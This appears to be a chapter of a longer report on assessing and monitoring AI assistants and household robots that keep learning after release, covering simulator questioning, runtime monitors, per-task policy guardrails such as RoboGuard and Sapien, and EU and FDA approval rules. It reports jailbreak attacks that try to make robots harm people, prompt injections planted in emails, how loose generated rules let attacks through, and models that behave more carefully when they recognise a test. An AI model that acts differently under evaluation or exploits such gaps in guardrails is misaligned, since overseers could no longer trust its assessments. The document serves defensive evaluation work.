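**The simulator differs from the home.** Verma and colleagues acknowledge in *Asking the Right Questions* that errors in a simulator can lead to errors in the model. A simulated flat may give every mug the same weight or leave out the oxygen tube on the carpet. A prediction that fails in the real flat is a sign of such an error, so the assessor should test some harmless predictions there, such as whether the robot can carry a full laundry basket. The 2023 paper leaves open when it is safe to question a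 system directly in the real world.

**The system behaves differently under questioning.** The module relies on what the system does in the simulator, so it is harder to mislead with a wrong self-description than an assessor who asks an agent whether it remembers a rule. Some systems can predict the results of their own actions without an external simulator, but a model built from those predictions will include any mistakes the system makes about itself. Language models that recognise tests may act more carefully in a simulator than in use. The assessor can check for this by comparing the module's model of the system with logs from the home to see whether the real behaviour is consistently worse.

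**The vocabulary leaves out the hazard.** Suppose it includes "the box is in the bin" but has no word for medicine. The module could describe exactly how the robot throws boxes away without mentioning that some contain heart tablets. The 2023 paper proves that a model learned with only some of the relevant facts will be correct but possibly incomplete.

If the robot bins some small boxes and keeps others in what looks like the same situation, it is probably responding to something that the vocabulary doesn't cover. The version for uncertain outcomes could hide this by recording a 30% chance that a box goes in the bin, when the robot is following a strict rule about printed lids. An assessor should therefore treat an unexplained percentage as a reason to look for a missing fact. If the robot bins every box, there will be no such inconsistency to notice, and somebody has to learn from the owner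 that medicine matters.

**The system changes during the questioning.** If the robot learns from each question, it will have changed between its first answer and its three-hundredth. Contradictory answers would be one sign of this, and the assessor can easily check by repeating the first few questions at the end. Questioning a copy with learning switched off avoids the problem, but the owner's robot may have learned more and changed by the time the assessor finishes.

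**The rule contains an "or".** The models can express only preconditions that must all hold at once. For example, an assistant may pay a bill if the account is familiar or the user has confirmed the payment, and no single model of this form fits both cases. The assessor would see that every candidate model had failed, and could try describing two separate ways of paying, one for each condition.

The method also describes what a system can do, not what it will choose to do. In most of these experiments, the module dictates the sequence of actions. It could establish that a hospital robot can deliver a box to any room on the ward, but a nurse who says "Take this to Mr Khan" needs to know which room the robot will choose. The discovery method comes somewhat closer to showing this, because the system chooses its own movements, but the module still specifies where they should lead. The description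 can therefore show an assessor which abilities could cause harm, but to learn what the robot will choose, the assessor has to give it instructions in the nurse's own words and see what it does.

### Language-model assistants and physical robots

The bill-paying assistant seems a good candidate for this kind of questioning, because its simulator only needs to be a copy of an inbox connected to a pretend bank. An assessor could begin with one ability, paying a bill, and five facts: whether the account is familiar, the amount is under $200, the user has confirmed the payment, the user is disputing the bill, and somebody has already paid it. This gives

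2⁵ = 32

situations, few enough to test all of them. Testing every situation also avoids the problem with "or". Since a language model can respond differently each time, the assessor might run each one 20 times, for a total of 640 runs.

Suppose the assistant later pays an unfamiliar account without confirmation, which the old results had ruled out. The assessor can then retest only the 16 situations in which the user hasn't confirmed the payment, which halves the work. Describing everything the assistant can do with email would be much harder, because no short list of facts covers what a message might mean.

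The experiments from Arizona State University described above didn't test language-model agents. Srivastava and Verma's tutorial includes a 2025 project that evaluates whether language models preserve the meaning of statements when they translate between formal and ordinary language. This is relevant because a module that explains its findings to a user in English must not lose a precondition in translation, but the project doesn't assess what an agent can do.

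*Evaluating More with Less* (2026) is closer to the assistant's case. It studies how to choose which tasks to run when there isn't enough money to test a software agent on all of them. It adapts seven strategies from regression testing and proposes six that estimate each task's difficulty without running the agent, then compares them with random selection and with a method that uses earlier agents' results. That last method favours tasks of medium difficulty, because a task that nearly every agent passes is of little use for ranking them.

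This is sensible for ranking agents but could be dangerous for re-assessing one user's assistant. Nearly every assistant may pass a test of refusing to pay an obvious fraudster, but an assessor should still repeat that test after the assistant learns something new.

The method is further from being usable on physical robots. The café robot was a model of Fetch, a real robot with one arm, but the experiment took place entirely in a simulator. The software also had complete information about every object, whereas a robot in a flat can't see inside a closed drawer or behind the sofa. Someone would have to build a simulator of each customer's home and update it as the family moves things around. Until that becomes cheap, the method is likely to help most with tasks that are much the same in every home, such as picking things up and putting them down, and least with habits the robot has learned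 from one family.

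## Monitoring the system in use

Questioning a robot in a simulator shows what it could do on the day of the assessment. If the robot keeps learning after it returns to use, the assessment may no longer describe it accurately. A company cannot have an engineer watch the robot in every home, so between assessments it has to rely on runtime monitors, which are programs that check a requirement while the system is running.

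A simple monitor reports only whether the system has broken a rule. Many monitors also return a margin, a number that is positive while the system follows the rule and negative when the system breaks it. The size of the margin shows how close the system came to the limit, so an assessor can notice a robot that gets slightly closer to breaking a rule every week.

### How a monitor computes a margin

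Suppose a robot's maker wants it to move slowly near people. When a person is within 1 metre, its speed must stay below 0.25 metres per second:

G((distance < 1) → (speed < 0.25))

The robot keeps this rule at any moment when the person is at least 1 metre away or the robot is slow enough. The monitor therefore computes two numbers, distance − 1 and 0.25 − speed, and takes the larger, since one of them is enough. The rule has to hold at every moment, so the monitor then takes the smallest result over time:

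margin = min over t of max(distance(t) − 1, 0.25 − speed(t))

Here are three readings as somebody walks towards the robot.

| Distance | Speed | Distance − 1 | 0.25 − speed | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 0.60 m/s | 0.50 | −0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 m | 0.20 m/s | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 m | 0.30 m/s | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The smallest value is −0.05, so the robot has broken the rule. For this kind of rule, the running margin can never rise, so after the second reading it can't end above 0.05, and after the third the run has failed whatever the robot does next. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) extends this idea to more complicated rules by computing a range that must contain the final margin of an unfinished run.

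The 0.50 in the table is in metres and the 0.05 is in metres per second, so comparing them makes little physical sense. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) recommends dividing each quantity by its known operating range. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) shows what can happen without this rescaling, using a robot that must have a position above 5, on a scale of 0 to 10, and a battery above 30%. At position 6, the combined margin is 1 whether the battery is at 31% or 100%, because the combined margin is the smaller of the two and the battery's is at least 1. If the ranges in the walking example are 4 metres and 1.4 metres per second, the three values become 0.125, 0.036 and −0.036. Rescaling never changes a value's sign, so violations stay negative.

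Nobody was near the robot during the first reading, so its margin, the largest of the three, is not evidence that the robot slows down for people. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a software library for building monitors that can treat the person's distance as given and measure only the robot's response. The first reading then scores infinity, because the rule would have held at any speed, while the other two keep their values of 0.05 and −0.05. An assessor should count only the finite scores as evidence about the robot.

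Rules with deadlines take longer to judge. If the robot must answer a call within five seconds, the monitor may have to wait five seconds before it can report a failure. The monitor can never report a violation of a goal with no deadline, such as F(room_tidy), because the robot might still tidy the room later.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also used monitors to find the cause of a failure in a simulated Toyota service robot. One rule required the whole robot to keep its distance from people and obstacles. Separate rules covered its perception, route planner and controller. When the researchers sabotaged the planner, the robot hit a desk, and the planner's margin turned negative before the whole robot's did. This is useful because, as Topcu and colleagues note, engineers of autonomous systems need to be able to trace a failure to its root cause.

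The simulator supplied the true position of every object, but in a flat the monitor relies on distances measured by the robot's own sensors. If the cameras miss a toddler, the margin stays well above zero even as the robot drives into the child.

Monitors can also check properties that a proof does not cover. In an example from Chalupa and colleagues, a signal must settle within 10 time units of a disturbance and then stay within 0.5 of some level for 8 units. One signal keeps oscillating, and even in its steadiest stretch it ranges from 1.75 to 3.0, which is 0.625 either side of the midpoint. It therefore breaks the rule, with a margin of 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125. A monitor checking a rule like this could have flagged the roll oscillations of NASA's F-15, which stayed within the bounds that the engineers had proved.

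### Rules written for one request

An engineer can write the speed rule before release because it is the same in every home, but few rules about payments are that general. Sending money is right if the user asked the assistant to refund a friend, but unauthorized if the user asked only for a summary of the inbox. Some newer systems therefore have a language model write rules for each request or situation, and ordinary code then enforces them, much as a shield does.

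*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plans against safety rules while the robot is in use. The designer supplies a few general rules, such as "do not harm humans", and a list of the robot's functions. While the robot is working, a separate language model reads its current map of rooms and objects. This model never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user can't use them to manipulate it. It applies each general rule to the map and writes the result as a formula in temporal logic, for example one that forbids driving to the spot where a person is standing. Another program translates the robot's plan into the same logic and checks it against the formulas. If the plan violates one, the robot doesn't carry it out.

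RoboGuard's rules can change during a task. In one test, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard generated a rule against approaching them and blocked the rest of the plan.

The researchers tried to make the robot carry out seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto a bystander. They worded each one in ten ways and tested it in three simulated settings, for 210 trials per attack method. The strongest prepared attack succeeded 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. Attackers who could read RoboGuard's internal state succeeded 5.2% of the time. On a real wheeled robot, the attack succeeded with all 35 harmful prompts when RoboGuard was off and none when it was on, and the robot still completed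 all ten harmless tasks. By the 3/n rule, 35 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 9%, so the simulated figures are more informative.

Google researchers have built a similar system, Conseca, for software assistants (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025, *Contextual Agent Security*). For each task, Conseca writes a set of rules, called a policy, from the user's request and other information the developer trusts. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets it send email only from Alice to addresses at her company, with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbids deleting anything. On 20 office tasks, an agent completed an average of 14.0 without any policy, 12.0 with Conseca and none with a fixed policy that banned all changes. During unrelated tasks, Conseca also kept the agent from following instructions in an email to forward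 security reports.

Conseca checks each action by itself, which isn't enough for a request like "refund the person who sent me money last week", because the recipient and the amount are unknown until the agent has read the transactions. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a newer system whose rules can depend on what the agent has already done and read. If the user writes "Pay my Acme invoice", the rules require the agent to read the list of invoices first, then to pay only Acme, and only the amount on the invoice.

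Sapien's policy writer gets the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the inbox, where a fraudster could have planted instructions. It drafts a policy, checks the draft against a list of common mistakes and corrects it. A second program then checks every action before the agent carries it out. If it blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason so that the agent can try something else, and the user doesn't have to answer a permission request.

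Some requests refer to instructions that the policy writer hasn't read, such as "Do the tasks on my to-do list". Sapien's initial policy allows the agent only to fetch the list, and Sapien completes the policy once the agent has it. When code can't check a condition, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document, Sapien uses a language model to answer a yes-or-no question about it.

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four models on AgentDojo (97 short tasks) and Toolathlon (108 longer ones). To measure security, they assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and looked for any permitted series of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal. They compared Sapien with a simpler policy in the style of Conseca, which only lists the tools the agent may use.

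| | No policy | List of permitted tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked, short tasks | 0% | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Attacks blocked, long tasks (one model) | 0% | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Average time per short task | 12–62 s | 30–62 s | 66–144 s |
| Average time per long task (one model) | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

With Sapien, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 short tasks than without a policy. Writing the policy takes most of the extra time, since an ordinary check takes less than a millisecond. A minute's delay hardly matters when an agent is paying the month's bills, but it would irritate a user who only wanted one email read out.

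### When the generated rule is wrong

RoboGuard provably enforces whatever formulas it generates. Its failures therefore come from missing or mistaken formulas, and some failures occurred because the model didn't treat a hammer as a possible weapon. In one set of tests, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the model reasoned step by step before writing the formulas, and 12.8% of the time when it didn't. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, so it can't protect heart tablets that the map labels as sweets.

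A rule that is too strict blocks legitimate work. One Sapien policy required the exact name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". On the long tasks, the agent worked around 84% of blocks within one retry. On the short tasks, which often had only one solution, the agent took an allowed action after only 17 of 54 blocks.

A rule that is too loose is more dangerous, and nothing in the log flags it. One policy specified which payment the agent could edit but not who could receive the money. But most of the attacks that got past Sapien exploited text that no exact rule could check for honesty. The bill-paying assistant has the same weakness, because a policy that lets it pay any invoice in the inbox also lets it pay a fraudulent one.

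Vague requests also produce loose rules. If the user writes "reply to Bob" and has emails from two Bobs, Sapien permits a reply to either. If the user names the wrong file to delete, Sapien permits the deletion. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could ask the user to clarify a vague request before writing the policy.

An assessor can find overly strict rules by reading the list of blocked actions. To find rules that are too loose, the assessor should sample the generated policies and test them with actions the user would clearly object to, such as paying a stranger.

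### Forecasting trouble

All these monitors judge an action the system has taken or is about to take. Forecasting further ahead is harder, but researchers have tried it within single tasks. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) studied 357 records of agents at work, looking for harmless steps that add up to a violation, such as reading a confidential file, summarizing it and emailing the summary to an outsider. In communication tasks, an agent that had reached even a mildly risky state had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, while in technical tasks the chance stayed below 5%. The model assumes that risk never falls during a task, so it predicts that every agent will eventually commit a violation. Only its short-range forecasts are therefore useful.

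Pacchiardi and colleagues want forecasts that cover weeks or months of learning. They propose to evaluate a system's behavioural trajectory, the path its abilities and tendencies follow as it learns in use. The evaluator aims to map the kinds of behaviour the system could develop and how likely each is, and to predict how a particular user's copy will develop.

To make the map, evaluators would build sandboxes, which are simulated environments where many copies of the system learn along different paths. The evaluators could write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to what the system does, or let the system choose what to do next. Feedback could come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflections. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause each copy's learning to test it, then let it continue.

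Suppose the bill-paying assistant's maker runs 1,000 copies through a simulated year. Some simulated users thank the assistant for paying quickly, others get annoyed by its questions, and a few are fraudsters. Once a simulated month, the maker tests whether each copy would pay an unfamiliar account without asking. Shao and colleagues' 100 rounds of simulated customer service resemble one copy's run through that year.

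These records become the training data for a predictive monitor. Each example contains the system's state at one time, the interactions that followed, and the behaviour measured afterwards in the sandbox. The monitor learns to forecast, for example, whether a real user's assistant will soon stop asking about unfamiliar accounts. It should also report how uncertain each forecast is, and raise an alarm if behaviour becomes harder to predict or somebody seems to be deliberately steering the system.

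### Two reasons the forecasts could fail

Forecasting works best when similar copies with similar experiences end up behaving similarly. In a chaotic system they don't. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a simple formula called the logistic map. Let x be an assistant's tendency to pay without asking, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), and suppose that each night's learning changes x to

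4x(1 − x)

This formula shows how sensitivity to small starting differences affects a forecast, although real assistants don't learn by it. The table compares two copies that start almost the same.

| Nights of learning | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 |

After three nights the copies still look alike, so a short sandbox test would be reassuring. After ten nights, one almost always asks and the other usually doesn't. If a monitor used the exact formula but measured the second copy's starting value as 0.300, its prediction for the tenth night would be badly wrong.

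In this example, small gaps roughly double each night on average, so a gap of 0.001 takes about nine nights to reach 0.5. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely would add only about ten nights of useful forecasts. The Lyapunov exponent measures this growth rate, but *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* cautions that it is a long-run average for tiny differences and that a real difference may grow faster for a while.

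It isn't known whether AI systems that learn from their users behave like this. *Chaos in reason* (2026) found a related effect in language models as they wrote out their reasoning. Two nearly identical runs stayed close while they produced the same words, then separated quickly after their first differing word. However, this effect occurs within a single answer. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) also lists one of the relevant growth rates as unmeasured for language models.

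The second obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, which mathematicians call attractors. One assistant might settle into asking about nearly every payment because its cautious user keeps rewarding the questions, while another might settle into never asking. Testing copies that start on the path to one state gives no information about the other. If 1,000 simulated paths all end well, then by the 3/n rule up to about 0.3% of such paths could still end badly, or 30 users out of 10,000. That calculation also assumes that real users resemble the simulated ones, and an attacker will look for the rare path.

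There is some evidence that language models settle into stable end states. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that when models held long conversations with copies of themselves, each moved towards its own characteristic kind of conversation, and repeated runs ended similarly. This is weaker evidence that a single system has several such states. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) examines how firmly a model stays in such a state when researchers disturb the text.

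Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that both obstacles are much easier to demonstrate than to rule out. Two copies of the system that diverge are enough to show sensitivity, and one run that ends in an unexpected state is enough to show another attractor. No number of sandbox runs without these results can prove that neither problem exists.

### Designing systems that are easier to forecast

Since some ways of learning should be more predictable than others, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest four design directions.

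One option is to use contractive updates, which shrink differences between copies. If each night's learning changed x to 0.5x + 0.2, a gap of 0.001 between two copies would shrink to less than a millionth after ten nights. But the effect of any single lesson would fade just as fast, which is another reason to keep the user's explicit limits in a separate list.

Developers can also choose what drives the learning. A system that seeks out new experiences reaches more of its possible end states, which helps developers map them, but it becomes more sensitive to small differences. A system that tries to avoid surprises is steadier, but it may get stuck in a bad state.

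Gated adaptation limits how much experience a system can accumulate, so that it stops learning before its forecasts become unreliable. In the logistics example, the company might allow a week of learning and then stop it until somebody has retested the assistant. Finally, a circuit-breaker pauses learning or rolls it back when a monitor can no longer predict the system's behaviour, or when the system moves towards a state that was never explored in the sandbox.

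Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that output filters are useful for blocking clearly harmful responses but do not make monitoring unnecessary, because a system may learn abilities or tendencies that a filter misses or catches too late. Developers also tune filters to the version they release, so a filter may fit the system less well as it learns. Their argument seems right for a household assistant, since a $90 payment to the wrong plumber looks the same as one to the right plumber.

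Another objection is that evaluators could retest the system after every learning step, as researchers do with programs that learn a few well-defined tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that a general-purpose system has too many possible tasks, and that every user's copy would need its own tests. This is a good argument against repeating the full test suite, but a short one may be practical. Running twenty important tests a night on each of 10,000 assistants would take 200,000 short software runs. Even if forecasting never works well, those tests would catch some of the worst changes by the next morning.

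Avoiding both obstacles may also be impossible for any general-purpose learning system. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this possibility and argue that experiments on today's systems are the way to find out.

### What exists so far

| Method | State of development |
|---|---|
| Monitors that return margins | Working software, including for robots |
| Rules generated for a task or situation | Research prototypes, one of them on a real robot |
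| Forecasts within one task | Early experiments on recorded runs |
| Sandboxes for long-term learning | Proposed, though some narrow benchmarks exist |
| Monitors that forecast what a system will learn | Proposed, with one early example for learning within a context window |
| Automatic pausing and rollback when forecasts fail | Proposed |

The position paper by Pacchiardi and colleagues contains no experiments of its own. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (2026) makes a similar proposal for systems already in use. When a monitor detects signs that an agent's behaviour may be drifting, the company would copy the agent into a sandbox and expose the copy to unfamiliar situations. This seems the easiest part to build first, because the company can start from a real user's assistant and doesn't have to guess what that user has taught it.

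### What to log and when to stop the learning

To investigate a failure, an assessor needs to reconstruct the system as it was at the time. The log should contain the user's exact words, the rules in force, every action and its margin, and any action that a rule blocked. It should also record whether each rule was actually tested, for example by a person coming near the robot. The company needs dated copies of the system's memory and software version, and the feedback the system learned from. A home robot's log could reveal a great deal about a family, so it is better to store distances and labels than video wherever they are enough.

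Some alarms call for an immediate stop, while others are only a reason to pause learning and look more closely.

| Alarm | What the system does now | What happens to learning |
|---|---|---|
| The margin near a person falls below zero | The robot stops | Pause until someone has read the log |
| The margin shrinks for several weeks on similar tasks | Carries on | Pause and repeat the old tests |
| Rules block many more actions than usual | Asks the user before serious actions | Pause until the company has checked the rules |
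| A test request gets a less safe answer | Asks the user before that kind of action | Restore the last copy that passed |
| Forecasts become very uncertain | Carries on | Pause and test a copy |

A company can't make these alarms too sensitive. If each of 10,000 assistants raised a false alarm once every 100 days, the company would have 100 to investigate every day. Pausing learning can also inconvenience the user, who may want to teach the assistant something that afternoon. The system should still accept explicit limits while learning is off, so that an instruction not to pay the builder takes effect at once.

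To undo an assistant's bad habit, the company has to find out when it began. Suppose the company has kept 30 nightly copies of the assistant's memory, and the assistant pays strangers without asking when it uses the latest copy. Testing the copy from the middle of the month shows which half contains the change, and repeating this finds the first bad copy in at most five rounds. The search assumes that the habit persisted once it appeared, and each round may need several runs because the assistant's answers vary. Restoring the last good copy also erases everything useful the assistant has learned since, so somebody should look through the later notes before discarding them.

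Monitoring can detect some problems too late to prevent harm. When a robot moves at 1.4 metres per second, a monitor that takes ten readings a second gets one every 14 centimetres. By the time it reports a negative margin, the robot is already too fast or too close, which is a reason to slow it while the margin is still positive. A system can also learn a bad habit between two tests, as Shao and colleagues' agent did with refunds, and may act on it several times before anybody notices.

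Other mistakes go unnoticed until somebody needs what is missing. A folder that keeps deleted files for 30 days won't help a user who first looks for a contract five months after it was deleted.

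## Approving a product that will keep changing

The law often requires some form of approval before a product is put into use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether most medical devices with significant risks may go on sale. In the European Union, the maker of a machine usually carries out its own conformity assessment to show that the machine meets the legal requirements, then signs a declaration that it does. For some riskier products, an independent organisation called a notified body must take part.

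Approval normally applies to one design. In one EU procedure, a notified body examines a type of machine, and the manufacturer must then ensure that every unit it builds conforms to that type. This is reasonable for circular saws, because the thousandth saw cuts like the first. An assistant that learns from its user keeps changing after approval, even if its version number stays the same.

The EU's newest AI legislation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps this idea. It amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in July. It includes a transitional rule for high-risk systems, which are those in uses the law considers especially dangerous to health, safety or rights. If a company sells one unit before the new requirements take effect, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The rule doesn't settle whether a system that rewrites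 its own parameters still has the same design.

### Changes the FDA agrees to in advance

A significant change to an authorised medical device normally requires a new application, but a manufacturer can use a predetermined change control plan to ask the FDA to authorise certain future changes together with the device. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) notes that this may be particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve. The current edition of the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), explains when a change still needs a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

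A predetermined change control plan describes the planned modifications to a product, how they will be developed, validated and introduced, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Suppose a company sells software that warns nurses when an intensive-care patient's breathing is about to fail. It catches 95% of these emergencies but raises so many false alarms that nurses have begun to ignore it. The company's plan might look like this.

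| Part of the plan | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Retrain the model every three months to reduce false alarms, with the same sensors, patients and purpose |
| Modification protocol | Test each version on 1,000 recorded emergencies kept out of training. Release it only if it catches at least 950 and raises fewer false alarms than the previous version |
| Impact assessment | A less sensitive model may miss unusual emergencies, so check the results for each age group and keep the previous version ready |

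A version that now caught only 93% of emergencies would have less than a 1% chance of passing this test. A version that still caught exactly 95% would fail about half the time, which is inconvenient for the company but safe for patients.

The plan works because the device has one purpose. The company knows what kind of change it will make. The recordings show whether each patient's breathing failed, so testers know the right answer. If every hospital gets the same version, one round of testing covers them all.

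A tidying robot would need a plan for changes that nobody can name yet. A reviewer couldn't derive a test from a description like "The robot will learn whatever chores its owner teaches it." Somebody would have to define success and list the limits for each new chore, and both may differ from one home to the next. The company would also have to assess the impact of lessons that owners haven't thought of.

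The number of separate changes causes trouble too. Suppose 1% of updates are harmful and the tests miss 5% of the harmful ones. Then one update in 2,000 is harmful and gets through. With four updates a year, the maker of the breathing alarm would expect this about once in 500 years. If 10,000 assistants each update themselves nightly, it would happen to

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5

of them every night. Each bad update would affect only one household instead of every hospital, but the company would have to find five new faults a day.

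A narrower plan seems possible for the assistant. The company could specify that the assistant may learn which bills its user considers routine, but only for familiar accounts and amounts under $200. It could then run twenty fixed requests each night to check that the assistant still asks about everything else. This plan couldn't cover "deal with my inbox", because that instruction can lead to almost any action the assistant can take.

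Neither product is a medical device in its ordinary use, so the FDA's system doesn't apply to them. No US federal agency has to approve a household robot before sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission mostly acts afterwards, for instance through recalls.

### The AI Act's exception for learning

Similarly, the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when somebody substantially modifies a high-risk system. In the definition that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a change after release is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

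The European Commission's *Recital 128* states that changes in a system that continues to learn shouldn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them beforehand and assessed them in the conformity assessment. The binding rule, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, also requires the provider to have included these changes in the technical documentation.

Scoring loan applicants, for example, is one of the uses the Act classes as high-risk. The provider of a scoring system might document that the system will adjust the weights of ten listed factors each month, within fixed ranges, and that its accuracy will stay above a stated level. Those adjustments wouldn't require a new assessment. If the system began to use applicants' shopping history as an eleventh factor, the exemption wouldn't cover that change, and the provider would probably have to repeat the assessment.

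It is less clear how specific the documentation has to be. The wording supports a strict reading, because the provider has to determine changes to the system "and its performance". A looser reading that accepted "the system will learn from its users" would exempt every learning system and make the rule pointless. On the strict reading, a provider that can't predict how well its system will work after learning can't use the exemption.

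Article 15(4) also requires high-risk systems that keep learning to be designed to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so its system could keep wrongly rejecting the same kind of person without receiving any data that would correct the error.

The European Union's 2026 amendment didn't change these provisions, but it delayed the high-risk requirements because the technical standards were late. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as scoring loans and screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amendment also introduces codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body is competent to assess. One covers systems that learn from their environment, and another includes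 agentic AI.

Paying a user's bills isn't a listed use, so the bill-paying assistant can change without triggering a new assessment. But a freelancer could also tell it to rank job applicants, which is a listed use. Under Article 25, whoever changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider has to help, unless it clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. Makers of general assistants will presumably include this prohibition in their terms. A single instruction may not count as a change of purpose, but a taskable system is so easy to repurpose that someone could do it without noticing.

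### Machines that learn, from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers most machines with a drive system and at least one moving part, which would normally include robots. The AI Act's high-risk requirements would also have applied to some of these machines, but the 2026 amendment moved them almost entirely into the machinery rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as relocating the protection. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

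That list includes the requirement on feedback loops, but not the AI Act's exemption for changes determined in advance. The Machinery Regulation defines a substantial modification more narrowly. A change counts only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. As a result, the machine must also need either new guards or protective devices that require altering its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

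Few things that a robot learns at home would meet this definition. Suppose a robot learns from its owner to carry pans of hot soup past a toddler. This raises the risk of a burn, but the remedy is to stop the robot from doing it, which may not require a guard or stronger legs. The manufacturer could also argue that it planned for the robot to learn.

The Machinery Regulation has stronger rules about safety functions. It requires a third party to assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* confirms. When the component is built into a machine, only the component needs this assessment, not the whole machine.

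For the tidying robot, this distinction separates two learned parts. The vision model that detects toddlers so that the shield can stop the arm performs a safety function, and would need outside assessment if it counts as self-evolving. The software that decides whether a small box is rubbish doesn't obviously perform a safety function, so the manufacturer could assess it internally, even though the software could mistakenly throw away heart tablets. A manufacturer could also avoid outside assessment by detecting people with a sensor that doesn't learn. That seems a good incentive, since such a sensor would be easier to verify.

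The meaning of "self-evolving" isn't settled. A narrow reading would exclude most machine-learning models, because they stop learning before release. Intertek (2025), a certification company, thinks the regulation's scope depends on a system's capabilities and not solely on when it learns, so these models could be covered. The Commission is writing a guide to the regulation, but in November 2026, about ten weeks before the rules applied, IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported that the Commission guide's editors hadn't yet agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions. Manufacturers therefore still had no official explanation of this category.

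Other requirements apply to any self-evolving control system within the regulation. The risk assessment must cover hazards the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended evolution. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules during learning if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Software that performs safety functions must record data about its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year.

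These rules are close to what an engineer would want for a shield, but one of them fits a taskable robot badly. A self-evolving control system must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space". A welding robot has both, but the household robot's task is harder to define. If the manufacturer defines it as "chores", the rule excludes almost nothing, and if the manufacturer lists towels, toys and beds, the owner can't teach the robot anything else. The movement space is easier to define, because the owner could mark the nursery as out of bounds and the robot could enforce that during every task.

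The regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. This could include a system throwing away a user's heart tablets, but not taking apart their half-finished jigsaw.

#### Who is responsible for what the robot learned?

Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who substantially modifies a machine legally becomes its manufacturer and has to assess it again, except non-professional users who modify their own machines for their own use. A care home that paid a technician to alter a robot's safety controls might therefore have to reassess the robot, but a private owner who taught their own robot a bad habit would not.

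When the robot learns the habit by itself, it is hard to name a person who carried out a modification. The duty then falls on the original manufacturer, which has to correct, withdraw or recall a machine as soon as it has reason to believe that the machine doesn't comply. Monitoring therefore matters legally, because a manufacturer that never checks what its robots have learned may have no reason to believe that anything is wrong.

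#### Is a household robot a household appliance?

The household robot may not fall under the Machinery Regulation. The regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. It doesn't define "household appliance", so a wireless humanoid that does the laundry might count as one.

Lawyers treat the question differently from one another. Mahler (2024) points out in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that the exclusion keeps some smart robots outside the regulation. Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026) lists the regulation among the rules that consumer robots must meet, and its examples of such robots include domestic cleaning devices.

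If the exclusion applies, the AI Act probably won't fill the gap. A regulated product can count as high-risk only if it needs third-party assessment, and under the 2026 amendment an assessment required solely for matters such as radio interference no longer counts. Mahler's main example is a service robot in a hospital. The manufacturer could face stricter rules for that robot than for a similar one sold to a family with small children, even though trained staff work around the hospital robot.

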